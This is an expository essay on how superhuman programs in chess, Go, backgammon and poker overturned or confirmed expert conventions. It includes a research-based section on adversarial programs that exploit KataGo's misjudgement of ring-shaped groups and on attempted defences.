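Chess players had played against superhuman programs for much longer than Go players had. Early engines used human knowledge to evaluate positions and were strong because they could calculate so many continuations. AlphaZero, which DeepMind developed after AlphaGo Zero, learned chess by self-play without human games. Its style surprised grandmasters who had long been used to losing to computers.

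AlphaZero often pushed a rook's pawn, the pawn nearest the left or right edge of the board, far up towards the enemy king, where it restricted the king and remained a danger for the rest of the game. Chess teachers tell beginners to bring out their pieces and fight for the centre first, and an early pawn move at the edge seems to do neither. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster, and Natasha Regan devoted much of their 2019 book *Game Changer* to AlphaZero's attacking ideas, including this one. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023), an early version of a study that tried to teach AlphaZero's ideas to top players, also includes advances of a rook's pawn to a4 or h4.

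AlphaZero also gave up material for long-term advantages. Players usually count a queen as nine points, a rook as five, a bishop or knight as three and a pawn as one, and they avoid trading a higher total for a lower one. Human players most often sacrifice pieces to force checkmate or win material back soon afterwards. AlphaZero would sacrifice material without a quick return if its pieces became more active.

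*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the study, describes a position in which a grandmaster placed a white bishop on e3, a natural move that develops a piece towards the centre. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, so that Black would attack it by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which is nine points of material for six. White stands better after this sacrifice because the pawn on h6 leaves the black king exposed, and would be lost if the pawn had not moved there.

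Teachers already presented the conventional values as rules with exceptions. AlphaZero found more exceptions, in positions where strong players weren't looking for them, but these don't make the values wrong in general.

### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

If AlphaZero has learned something that grandmasters don't know, it may be hard to find in AlphaZero's games, because people interpret the games with ideas they already have. Schut and colleagues examined the network's internals instead.

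Earlier evidence suggested that human and machine knowledge overlapped only in part. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts emerged in AlphaZero's network during training, although it had never seen a human game. In Go, Facebook AI (2019) reported that its program ELF OpenGo stopped getting better at predicting professionals' moves after less than a tenth of its training, but kept getting stronger as a player.

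Each layer of a neural network represents a position as a long list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these activations, given by a list of weights. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

They chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart in strength, disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas that the program had learned late in its training. In each position, AlphaZero's search produced the line of play it preferred and other lines it had judged inferior. The team then looked for weights v that satisfied

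v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ stands for the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ for those after t moves of an inferior one. The concept score therefore had to be at least as high all along the preferred line. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality runs the other way. Many sets of weights can meet these conditions, so the team took the one with the smallest total size, ignoring signs. This tends to set most weights to zero and removes irrelevant information.

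The method produced a large number of candidates, many of which were familiar ideas or applied to a single position. The team first filtered them for teachability, which removed 97.6 per cent. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained the same earlier version on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It learned considerably more from the concept's own positions.

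The second filter tested for novelty. The team derived one set of basic directions in the network's space from AlphaZero's games and another from grandmasters' games, then tried to rebuild each concept from each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's set gave the smaller error, no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

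The novelty test compares a concept only with games grandmasters played. A grandmaster may understand an idea but seldom get the chance to use it, or may reject it as too risky against a human opponent. The test also represents human games through AlphaZero's network, which may not capture distinctions that matter to people.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones. The deeper layers drive its stronger play, so they evidently contain something useful, but here too it doesn't follow that this is a concept a person could learn.

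### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues therefore tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player worked on three or four concepts over three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, the players chose a move in each position. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

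| Grandmaster | Before instruction | After instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The players called some of the ideas clever and new. One player solved none of the four puzzles for the concept behind the queen sacrifice before instruction, and two afterwards. In another puzzle, he called a pawn advance that opened lines near White's own king "not natural".

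The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error doesn't fit its other figures. If players improved on eight concepts, got worse on two and gained 11 puzzles in total, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.32. At 0.32, the average gain would still be more than twice the standard error, so the result could be real, but it is much less certain than the paper implies. This calculation also assumes that the 13 results are independent, although each player contributed three or four of them.

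The larger problem is the lack of a control group. The third-phase puzzles may have been easier by chance, even though the team assigned puzzles to the two phases at random. The players may also have learned the more general lesson that the right answer in this experiment tends to be a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think top players are less susceptible to it because they search for unusual ideas anyway.

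Showing a second group of players AlphaZero's continuations in random positions before the final puzzles would have helped separate the two explanations. The team made this comparison when it taught the neural network, but not when it taught the grandmasters. Each grandmaster also studied different concepts, so it is impossible to tell whether one player learned more than another or simply had easier material.

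Schut and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, which is all the data support. The results suggest that very strong players can learn to choose AlphaZero's moves more often after seeing a few examples. The experiment didn't test whether the players went on to use the ideas in their own games, or won more often because of them.

### How players received the new ideas

Many professionals welcomed the change. Baker and Fan quote Shi Yue, a world champion, as saying that AlphaGo had brought many new elements to the game. Fan Hui's world ranking rose from the 600s to the 300s after several months of practice against the program, according to The World of Chinese. Yang Rong, a retired player who had captained Ke Jie's team, said that he and his friends had tried AlphaGo's moves as children and that their teachers had scolded them for it. He wondered whether such training had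 held players back.

Ke Jie's reaction was more mixed. After losing to Master online, he wrote that people had spent thousands of years improving and the computer was now telling them it was all wrong. During the 2017 match, he said he had once thought he knew half the truth about Go but now put the figure at 2 per cent. He still adopted AlphaGo's moves. After returning to human opponents, he wrote that playing against people was relaxed and happy.

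Other critics accepted that the program was stronger but objected to its effect on the game. Lin Jianchao, vice-president of the Chinese Weiqi Association, said that Go was an experiment for Google but a career, a culture and a heritage for the people who played it.

In 2016, Lee Sedol said that AlphaGo's moves had made him wonder whether the ones he knew were right, and that he needed to study Go more. When he retired in November 2019, he told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even becoming the best human player would not put him at the top, because there was now an opponent that nobody could defeat. He was more positive in *8 years later* (Lee, 2024), published on Google's own blog, where he wrote that players around the world had used AlphaGo to look for new moves and strategies, and that Go had become more popular in Korea after his match against AlphaGo.

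## Chess endgames, backgammon openings and poker bets

KataGo's win rates are estimates, because nobody can calculate the result of a Go opening. When only a few pieces are left on a chessboard, a computer can calculate the exact result. In backgammon, which uses dice, a program can play a position out thousands of times and average the results. Six-player poker may have no single correct strategy, so the evidence comes mainly from programs' wins against particular people. Programs contradicted expert advice in chess, backgammon and poker.

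### Two bishops against a knight

An endgame tablebase lists every possible chess position with a given set of pieces, and the result of each if both sides play perfectly. A program fills in the list by working backwards from checkmate. Suppose White has a king and two bishops, and Black has a king and a knight:

1. The program marks as lost every position in which Black is to move and is already checkmated.
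2. It takes back one White move from each of these positions, in every possible way. White can win from all the resulting positions, so it marks them as won.
3. It looks for positions in which every legal Black move leads to a position marked as won for White, and marks these as lost for Black.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it finds nothing new to mark.

The program marks a position as won for White if it is White's turn and at least one move wins, or if it is Black's turn and every move loses. The round in which it marks a position shows how long the win takes against the best defence. White cannot force a win from the positions left unmarked at the end. Captures lead to endings with fewer pieces, so the program needs the results for those endings first.

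In *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, Stiller (1996) credits the mathematician Richard Bellman with observing in 1965 that a computer could store all the positions of an ending and solve it this way. In an ending without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the result, so the program can restrict one king to ten of the 64 squares. With five pieces, that leaves 10 × 64⁴ arrangements, or about 168 million, for each choice of which side moves next.

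In 1851, Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling judged that two bishops usually beat a knight, but not if Black, with the knight, can reach a certain defensive set-up in a corner. They published no analysis to support this. Every authority since had agreed with them, according to *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983), an article in the chess endgame magazine *EG*. Its author, Roycroft, had shown in 1972 that White could drive Black out of the corner. He couldn't tell whether Black could then rebuild the set-up in another corner, but wrote that it looked as if Black could.

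Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, who had built a chess computer called Belle, asked Roycroft which five-piece ending to examine, and Roycroft chose this one without hesitation. Belle's computation showed that White wins, except in unusual positions where Black can draw quickly. White wins even against the set-up that Kling and Horwitz had thought safe, but may need 66 moves without a capture.

Roycroft divided the longest win into five phases. White spends 11 or 12 moves freeing the pieces from poor squares, and Black needs another 14 or 15 to reach the defensive set-up. White then forces Black out with a manoeuvre similar to the one Roycroft had found in 1972. The fourth phase lasts about 23 moves and was in no book. Black often seems close to escaping but never rebuilds the set-up, and Roycroft described White's progress as having at times "excruciating slowness and mystery". White wins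 the knight in the last dozen moves. Human analysis had reached the third phase but not the fourth, which was too long and obscure to work out by hand.

Roycroft warned against blindly trusting computers in relatively unexplored territory, but he found the demonstration convincing. Stiller reports that two independent computer analyses refuted the 1851 verdict. A finished tablebase is also easy to check, because each entry depends only on the entries for positions one move away. A second program can therefore test every entry without repeating the first program's work.

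The tablebase shows that White can win, but it doesn't provide a method people can learn. In *Brace of bishops*, a 1991 Spectator column, a player recalls winning this ending in 1975, when theorists regarded it as a draw. He didn't know the correct strategy and tried to crowd the black king and knight into a corner. His win was no evidence against the theory, because his opponent may have defended badly. Bad defence can't explain the tablebase's result, because the tablebase covers every defence.

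Thompson also found that a queen could win against two bishops, in as many as 71 moves. Salvio in 1634 and Lolli in 1763 had both considered this endgame a draw in general, and their assessment had stood almost unchanged until then.

### The fifty-move rule

A chess player can claim a draw if the last fifty moves by each player include no capture or pawn move. The Spanish writer Ruy López introduced the rule in 1561 to stop players from continuing indefinitely in positions that cannot be won. People once believed that fifty moves were enough for any winnable ending, which would mean the rule never deprived anyone of a win.

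Human analysts found exceptions before computers did. From 1928 FIDE, the international chess federation, allowed extra moves in endings that theoretically needed more than fifty. In 1984 it named three such endings and allowed 100 moves for each. Roycroft had already pointed out that Belle's 66-move win required another exception. In 1989 FIDE cut the allowance to 75 moves and extended the list to six endings, including two bishops against a knight and a queen against two bishops.

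Computers kept finding longer wins. Stiller's program found one that took 243 moves, and by 2008 the record was 517 moves just to reach a simpler ending. Many of these wins involved positions that hardly ever occur in real games, and the moves seemed random to people. FIDE had removed all exceptions to the fifty-move rule in 1992.

The tablebases had disproved the belief that fifty moves were always enough, but FIDE didn't have to change the rule, because a limit on the length of games can be worth having even if it sometimes turns a win into a draw. Many tablebases don't account for the limit, so they may list a position as won when the defender could claim a draw in a tournament. Some positions with two bishops against a knight are therefore draws in practice, though not for the reason Kling and Horwitz gave. Correspondence players, who have days for each move, can use a tablebase to claim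 a win or draw in positions with up to seven pieces, and the fifty-move limit doesn't apply to those claims.

### How TD-Gammon learned backgammon

Backgammon players roll two dice and race their checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 spaces, called points. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the start. Two or more checkers on a point are safe and block the opponent. A win normally scores one point, or two if the loser has not yet taken any checkers off the board.

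*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) estimates that backgammon has more than 10²⁰ possible positions, far too many for a tablebase. Looking far ahead is also impractical, because there are 21 different dice rolls and an average of about 20 legal moves for each. A program therefore has to judge positions without calculating to the end of the game.

Gerald Tesauro built TD-Gammon at IBM in the early 1990s. Its neural network estimated the chances of each result from a given position. During training, the program played both sides, using the network to rate the position after every legal move and choosing the move with the highest rating. The network started with random weights, so the first games were very bad and could last thousands of moves.

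The letters TD stand for temporal difference, because the network learned from the difference between one prediction and the next. After each move, the training procedure changed the network's weights, w, by

Δw = α × (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

where the sum runs over all positions k from the start of the game to the current one, t. Yₜ is the prediction for position t, and ∇Yₖ shows how a small change in each weight would alter the prediction for position k. The constant α sets the size of each correction. Suppose the network gives White a 60 per cent chance of winning, then 70 per cent one move later. The earlier figure was probably too low, so the procedure adjusts the weights to raise it. It also corrects the predictions for earlier positions, by amounts that shrink with distance if λ is between 0 and 1. At the end of the game the actual result takes the place of the next prediction, and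 over many games this information spreads back to the opening.

Tesauro had previously trained a network called Neurogammon on recorded expert games. A self-taught network that received only the number of checkers on each point matched Neurogammon after 200,000 games. Tesauro then added features he had designed for Neurogammon. Such features can describe, for example, how strong a blockade is. The combined system was much stronger than any earlier program. TD-Gammon had some human guidance about what to look for in a position, but it didn't learn to imitate human moves.

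The dice helped too, because they led the program into a wide range of positions, much as added random noise did for AlphaGo Zero.

### The end of slotting

TD-Gammon played the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 differently from most experts. For 30 years, nearly all experts had used the 1 to move a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point, a play called slotting. This leaves the checker alone, and the opponent can hit it with 15 of the 36 possible rolls. If the opponent misses, the player can bring up a second checker and build a strong blocking position. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to separate the two checkers that start furthest back, moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point.

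Players tested this choice with rollouts, in which a program plays the game to the end several thousand times after each candidate move, with different dice each time. The move with the better average result is judged to be better. In 1992 Bill Robertie, a former world champion, published a TD-Gammon rollout in the magazine Inside Backgammon that showed slotting was inferior for these rolls. A few top players tried the alternative with notable success in tournaments, and others followed. Tesauro reports that by 1995 slotting had virtually disappeared from tournaments. He had an interest in his program's influence, but his readers could check his account against public play.

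A rollout is stronger evidence than the network's rating of a position, because the rules decide who wins each game. Luck also matters less as the number of games grows. If a quarter of games end in a double win or loss, the standard deviation of a single result is about 1.3 points, and the average of 10,000 games has a standard error of about 0.013 points.

Playing more games does not correct mistakes in the program's play. If it plays badly after a particular opening move, it will undervalue that move however many games it plays. In the 1992 rollout, the same program proposed the new play and played out the games that supported it. Tesauro thought this was a minor problem in practice, because experts had found that even programs of intermediate strength usually gave reliable rollouts for ordinary moves, though not for decisions about doubling the stakes. TD-Gammon's choices of move were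 also better than its estimates of positions, for a related reason. The estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, but the errors for two positions that differ by one move tend to be similar and largely cancel when the program compares them.

TD-Gammon also cast doubt on a play from the final of the 1988 World Cup. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4. He hit an opposing checker and brought two of his own to his 7 point, where they blocked the opponent. Three leading commentators agreed with the play. TD-Gammon made the same hit but used the rest of the roll to advance two checkers from the 21 point to the 17 point. Players had thought the 21 point was a better defensive position, but a rollout of 10,000 games for each play favoured TD-Gammon's choice by nearly a tenth of a point, far more than luck would explain. Many experts concluded that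 they had underrated the 17 point.

TD-Gammon changed how experts play backgammon, although it did not beat them. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against Robertie and two other leading players. Version 2.0 lost 7 points over 38 games against top players, and version 2.1 lost to Robertie by one point over 40 games. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's best players, studied dozens of its games and thought it evaluated positions far better than he did, although he could still outplay it in some technical situations. So a program can correct a convention in one part of a game even if it is slightly weaker than experts overall.

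### Pluribus and the donk bet

In Texas hold'em poker, each player has two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with everyone else. Before the first of four betting rounds, one player must bet a fixed amount, called the big blind, and another must bet half as much, called the small blind. Players can then fold, call (match the current bet) or raise.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Pluribus to play six-player, no-limit poker. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player who alternates positions with the opponent has a strategy that will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Six-player games offer no such guarantee. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but a game may have many equilibria, and if players each choose a different one, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm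 therefore set the practical goal of consistently beating elite professionals (*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, 2019).

Pluribus learned by a form of self-play called counterfactual regret minimisation. The program started by playing randomly and simulated hands in which it controlled all six players. After each hand, it reviewed one player's decisions and used all the players' strategies to calculate what the alternatives would have won. Suppose the player's current mix of actions wins 5 chips on average, while raising would have won 9 and calling 2. The program adds 4 to its running total of "regret" for raising and subtracts 3 from the total for calling. In later hands, it chooses actions with higher regret more often.

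The method generates all the hands it learns from, so Pluribus had no human games to copy. Brown and Sandholm simplified the game, for example by grouping similar hands and considering at most 14 bet sizes at a time, but they didn't tell the program which kinds of bet were good. Training took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 at cloud computing prices of the time.

During a real game, Pluribus used this stored strategy mainly in the first betting round and then searched for a better one as play continued. It also worked out how it would play every hand it might hold, so that its bets wouldn't give away its cards. If a player bets only with the best possible hand, for instance, opponents soon learn to fold.

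Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats. In one, five professionals from a pool of 13 played against a single copy for 12 days. In the other, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played alone against five copies, which could not collude. All the professionals had won more than $1 million at poker, and they were paid extra for doing well. The researchers used a statistical technique to reduce the effect of luck on the results. The table gives Pluribus's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

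| Match | Hands | Average win | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals, one Pluribus | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| One professional, five copies (both players) | 10,000 | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |
| Elias alone | 5,000 | 40 | 22 | 0.033 |
| Ferguson alone | 5,000 | 25 | 20 | 0.107 |

An average of 48 is a very high win rate at this level, but the estimate is imprecise. The usual 95 per cent range runs from about −1 to 97, and the p-values are one-sided, so they apply only to whether Pluribus was winning. Together, the results in the two formats make luck an unlikely explanation for its success.

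Pluribus contradicted one piece of poker wisdom and confirmed another. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* notes that professionals usually consider a "donk bet" a mistake. This is a bet at the start of a round by a player who ended the previous round by calling. Pluribus made such bets far more often than professionals do. Conventional wisdom also says to avoid "limping", which means entering a hand by just calling the big blind, except in the small blind, where the player has already paid half. Pluribus tried limping early in its training and gradually gave it up except in the small blind.

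The matches are weak evidence about donk bets. Pluribus won with a whole strategy, and it could have won despite these bets. Testing it against the same opponents with donk bets disallowed would have been more informative, but Brown and Sandholm report no such test. Donk bets may also work less well for people than for Pluribus. Elias told AFP (*AI program beats pros in six-player poker*, 2019) that its main strength was mixing its actions at random, which most people cannot do consistently. Someone who donk bets only with certain hands gives opponents information that Pluribus would have hidden.

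Carnegie Mellon University developed Pluribus with Facebook. When the results came out, Brown said in a university announcement that some of the program's strategies might change how professionals play. The team withheld the code because it could have damaged online poker. Players could learn from the published hands, but they couldn't use Pluribus to analyze their own positions, as Go players can with KataGo.

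### Comparing proof, simulation and match results

More computing would add nothing to the tablebase for two bishops against a knight, which is already complete and could be wrong only because of a programming error. In backgammon, a longer rollout reduces the effect of the dice, but better evidence about an opening also requires a stronger program, or several programs with different weaknesses. Playing more hands of poker would give a more precise measure of Pluribus's advantage, but it would not show which of its habits produced that advantage. The result would also depend on the opponents, because a bet that makes money against players who fold too often may lose money against players who call.

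Experts didn't change their practice in proportion to the strength of the evidence. Backgammon players abandoned slotting within about three years because of simulations and tournament results. They lost nothing by trying the other move, and they could soon use it in an ordinary game. Thompson's proof was much more certain, but it concerned a rare ending and a winning method that people found hard to understand.

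The programs also confirmed many human beliefs. In 1864 Alfred Crosskill claimed that a rook and bishop sometimes need more than fifty moves to beat a rook, and Thompson's computation showed he was right. Friedrich Amelung, a Latvian player, argued in the early 1900s that two knights had no hope against a rook and bishop. Max Euwe, a former world champion, rejected this in 1940. Stiller's computer results supported Amelung over Euwe, so Stiller called for a new appreciation of Amelung's accuracy.

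In its first few thousand games, TD-Gammon learned to hit enemy checkers, avoid leaving its own exposed and occupy new points, as human players already did. Its independent discovery of these tactics is evidence that they are sound, as AlphaGo Zero's discovery of human corner sequences was in Go. Pluribus's rejection of limping also supports human advice, but less strongly, because here too the evidence comes from a whole strategy rather than a test of limping alone. Such agreement attracts less attention than a surprising move, so famous surprises are a poor guide to how often experts are wrong.

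## When superhuman Go programs are wrong

Go players changed their openings largely because programs that could beat them rated other moves higher. KataGo has judged one kind of position less accurately than a beginner would, but in ordinary play the best programs are so far ahead that following them seems reasonable. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul, but he had a two-stone handicap, worth roughly 18 points according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought a person might need six stones. Before the match, Shin said it was "currently impossible" to beat AI in an even game (International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*).

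### A program trained only to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program they call an adversary to beat the strongest KataGo network of the time, which did not learn during the games. The adversary began with random weights and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a self-play program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network. The team first trained the adversary against early versions of KataGo, moved to stronger versions as the adversary improved, and then let KataGo search more deeply.

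A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules KataGo had trained with, stones that a human player would concede as lost stay on the board and keep the territory around them from counting. The first adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while such stones were still there, and won 99.9 per cent of the games. The team stopped this by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and then trained another adversary.

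The second adversary needed about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, where the team estimates KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million simulations per move, which can take over an hour on a high-end home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. That sample is small, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the loss rate is entirely above 50 per cent.

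The adversary is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a novice and one of the researchers, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. After more than 2,300 games on the KGS server, it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. A program this weak could beat KataGo only by exploiting a particular mistake that KataGo makes.

### Ring-shaped groups

The adversary builds a small group of stones that looks certain to die. KataGo surrounds it with stones that form a ring. The adversary then encloses the ring from outside, often over more than 100 moves. KataGo could usually save the ring with an obvious move, such as capturing the small group inside. But it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until just before the adversary captures the ring.

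David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network passes information about liberties, the empty points next to a group, along the connected stones and doesn't detect when that information has returned to its starting point. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. Wang and colleagues made small changes to some positions, such as swapping the colour of one stone, which broke the ring but hardly affected the score or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated each original position and its altered version very differently. This is good evidence that the ring shape causes the error, but it doesn't confirm Wu's explanation.

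Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reported that he then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on KGS, without computer help during play. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost certainly beat any opponent.

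### Why self-play left the error in place

In self-play, both sides have the same blind spot. A program that rates rings as safe has no reason to attack one or defend its own. Rings are also rare in normal games, so the network trains on few examples. The value network learns from who won, so a ring that survives because nobody attacked it counts as evidence that rings are safe. This is an inference from the training method, but it fits what Wang and colleagues found.

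Idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training covers only a small fraction of possible positions. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compared AlphaZero-style programs with exact solutions in Connect Four and Chomp, two games much smaller than Go. The programs played well but made decisive mistakes where they had to preserve an advantage over many moves. Each network trained on targets that its own changing evaluations had helped to produce, so an early mistake could distort later training games.

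### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original adversary could no longer win when KataGo searched before each move. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the new network at 4,096 simulations.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a further-trained version of Wu's defence and two defences of their own. For the first, they alternately trained an attacker and KataGo's defence against it for nine rounds. For the second, they trained a new Go program with a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, which might make a large ring hard to follow. The new program used a vision transformer, which can relate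 distant parts of the board directly. The team then trained new attackers against each of the three defences.

| Defence | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 simulations | At 65,536 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 65% | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

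These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the first three rows cover KataGo networks at different stages of training, the last covers a separate program, and the attackers differ throughout. The transformer program had also trained for much less time than KataGo, though it won two of three games against professionals. Since it was vulnerable too, the convolutional design is unlikely to be the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, because a program that only plays an opponent like itself may stop exploring.

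Each defence worked well against attacks it had trained on, but new attackers succeeded with rings of a different size or with different stones inside. An amateur can defend against all of these by capturing the inner group in time. One attacker found a different mistake. KataGo needlessly gave up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. The attacker won 91 per cent of games at 512 simulations but did less well against deeper search.

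The nine-round defence also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. The hardened version lost 66 per cent of its games against the network it had started from.

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo's update log lists stronger networks from March and April 2026, so the published win rates don't show how vulnerable the current ones are. Tseng and colleagues mention a 2024 network that combined the two designs and resisted the attack better, but still misjudged some rings.

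### Whether to defer to a stronger player

The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that programs should not be called superhuman if strong amateurs can beat them. Tseng and colleagues define a standard that captures part of this objection. A program is "human-robust" if there is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently do much better. None of the programs they tested met this standard. But someone who wants to know whether an opening convention is wrong only needs an engine that is reliable about openings, even if it fails elsewhere.

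How much to trust an engine over an expert depends on the type of position, not just on the engine's overall win rate. Suppose, for illustration, that an engine misjudges who is winning in 0.1 per cent of opening positions, an expert does so in 5 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the engine is right about 98 per cent of the time. Now suppose that in ring positions the engine is wrong 90 per cent of the time and the expert 1 per cent, again with unrelated mistakes. The engine is then right in only about 0.1 per cent of disagreements.

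Ordinary openings are much closer to the first case. They occur constantly in self-play, and both sides gain by finding a better reply. The ring attack requires an opponent to deliberately build a rare kind of position. Many professionals and amateurs studied with KataGo after its release in 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. Shin's wins in 2026 don't weaken the case for trusting engines in ordinary play either, given his handicap.

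Still, engines make mistakes in openings that people play. The "Flying Dagger", a complicated joseki associated with the professional Mi Yuting, has variations in which a player must find unusual moves to avoid falling behind. Wu had to add a large collection of these variations to KataGo's training, and Wang and colleagues report that other programs still played some of them badly. Programs have also misjudged ladders, or zigzag chases, so KataGo has separate code for reading them. An engine's confidence is not a reliable sign that it has avoided such mistakes, since KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent when its ring was about to be captured.

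Even a correct evaluation may be poor advice for a person. In the first game in Seoul, Shin's estimated chance of winning briefly exceeded 99 per cent, but he made a serious error and lost. The estimate was based on stronger play than he managed. A player may do better with a move that leads to a slightly worse position if they understand what to do next.

### Checking a surprising move

Deeper search corrects some errors. Pelrine's team took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 simulations, had made its losing mistake against an earlier adversary. With 500,000 simulations, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. The team then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while using a million simulations. With a billion, it still chose a losing move in all five. KataGo's judgment may therefore be wrong even when it stays the same with more search.

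More search usually changes little in openings. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes an analysis of openings on a small 9-by-9 board that is much larger than the previous edition's. Most lines previously rated as draws were still rated as draws, although the ratings of some other moves changed considerably.

A second engine helps most if it is likely to make different mistakes. Without further training, the adversary built to beat KataGo won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other self-taught programs. Those rates are low, but a beginner should almost never beat either program. People have since used ring attacks against both programs and other leading ones. Several engines that learned by self-play can therefore give the same wrong evaluation. People are a more independent check in some positions. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) notes that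 people can reason out some chess problems that are difficult for superhuman programs.

Playing the position out is a stronger test if the opponent tries hard to refute the engine's evaluation, which a copy of the same engine may not do. Wang and colleagues constructed a position that Black can always win simply by connecting two black groups whenever White threatens to separate them. KataGo lost 40 per cent of its games as Black against a copy of itself. Anyone relying on those games would have badly underestimated Black's position. An opponent trained to find weaknesses, or a person who already suspects one, tests the evaluation better.

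The early 3-3 invasion has survived this kind of test. Separately trained programs came to play it, and professionals have had years of tournament games in which to punish it. An opponent who knows how to attack can capture the ring of stones that KataGo rates as safe, and Lee's move 78 fails if Black finds the right replies. In both cases, players can follow the refutation on the board and see who loses the stones. They can't do this when an engine rates one quiet opening move a single percentage point above another.

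## The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture

A mathematical proof leaves less room for doubt than an engine's rating of a Go opening. OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that its model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and mathematicians outside the company had already checked the proof by then.

### The problem and the evidence for the conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. For five points the answer is seven pairs, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*. Exact answers soon become too hard to find as n increases, so mathematicians study how fast the maximum grows. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

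Erdős showed that a carefully scaled grid does better, with about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. As n grows, log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so the exponent falls towards 1. He also showed that the number of pairs is always below a constant times n^(3/2), because two circles of radius 1 cross in at most two points, so two points can share at most two neighbours at distance 1. In 1984 Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter reduced the exponent in this upper limit to 4/3, and nobody has reduced it since.

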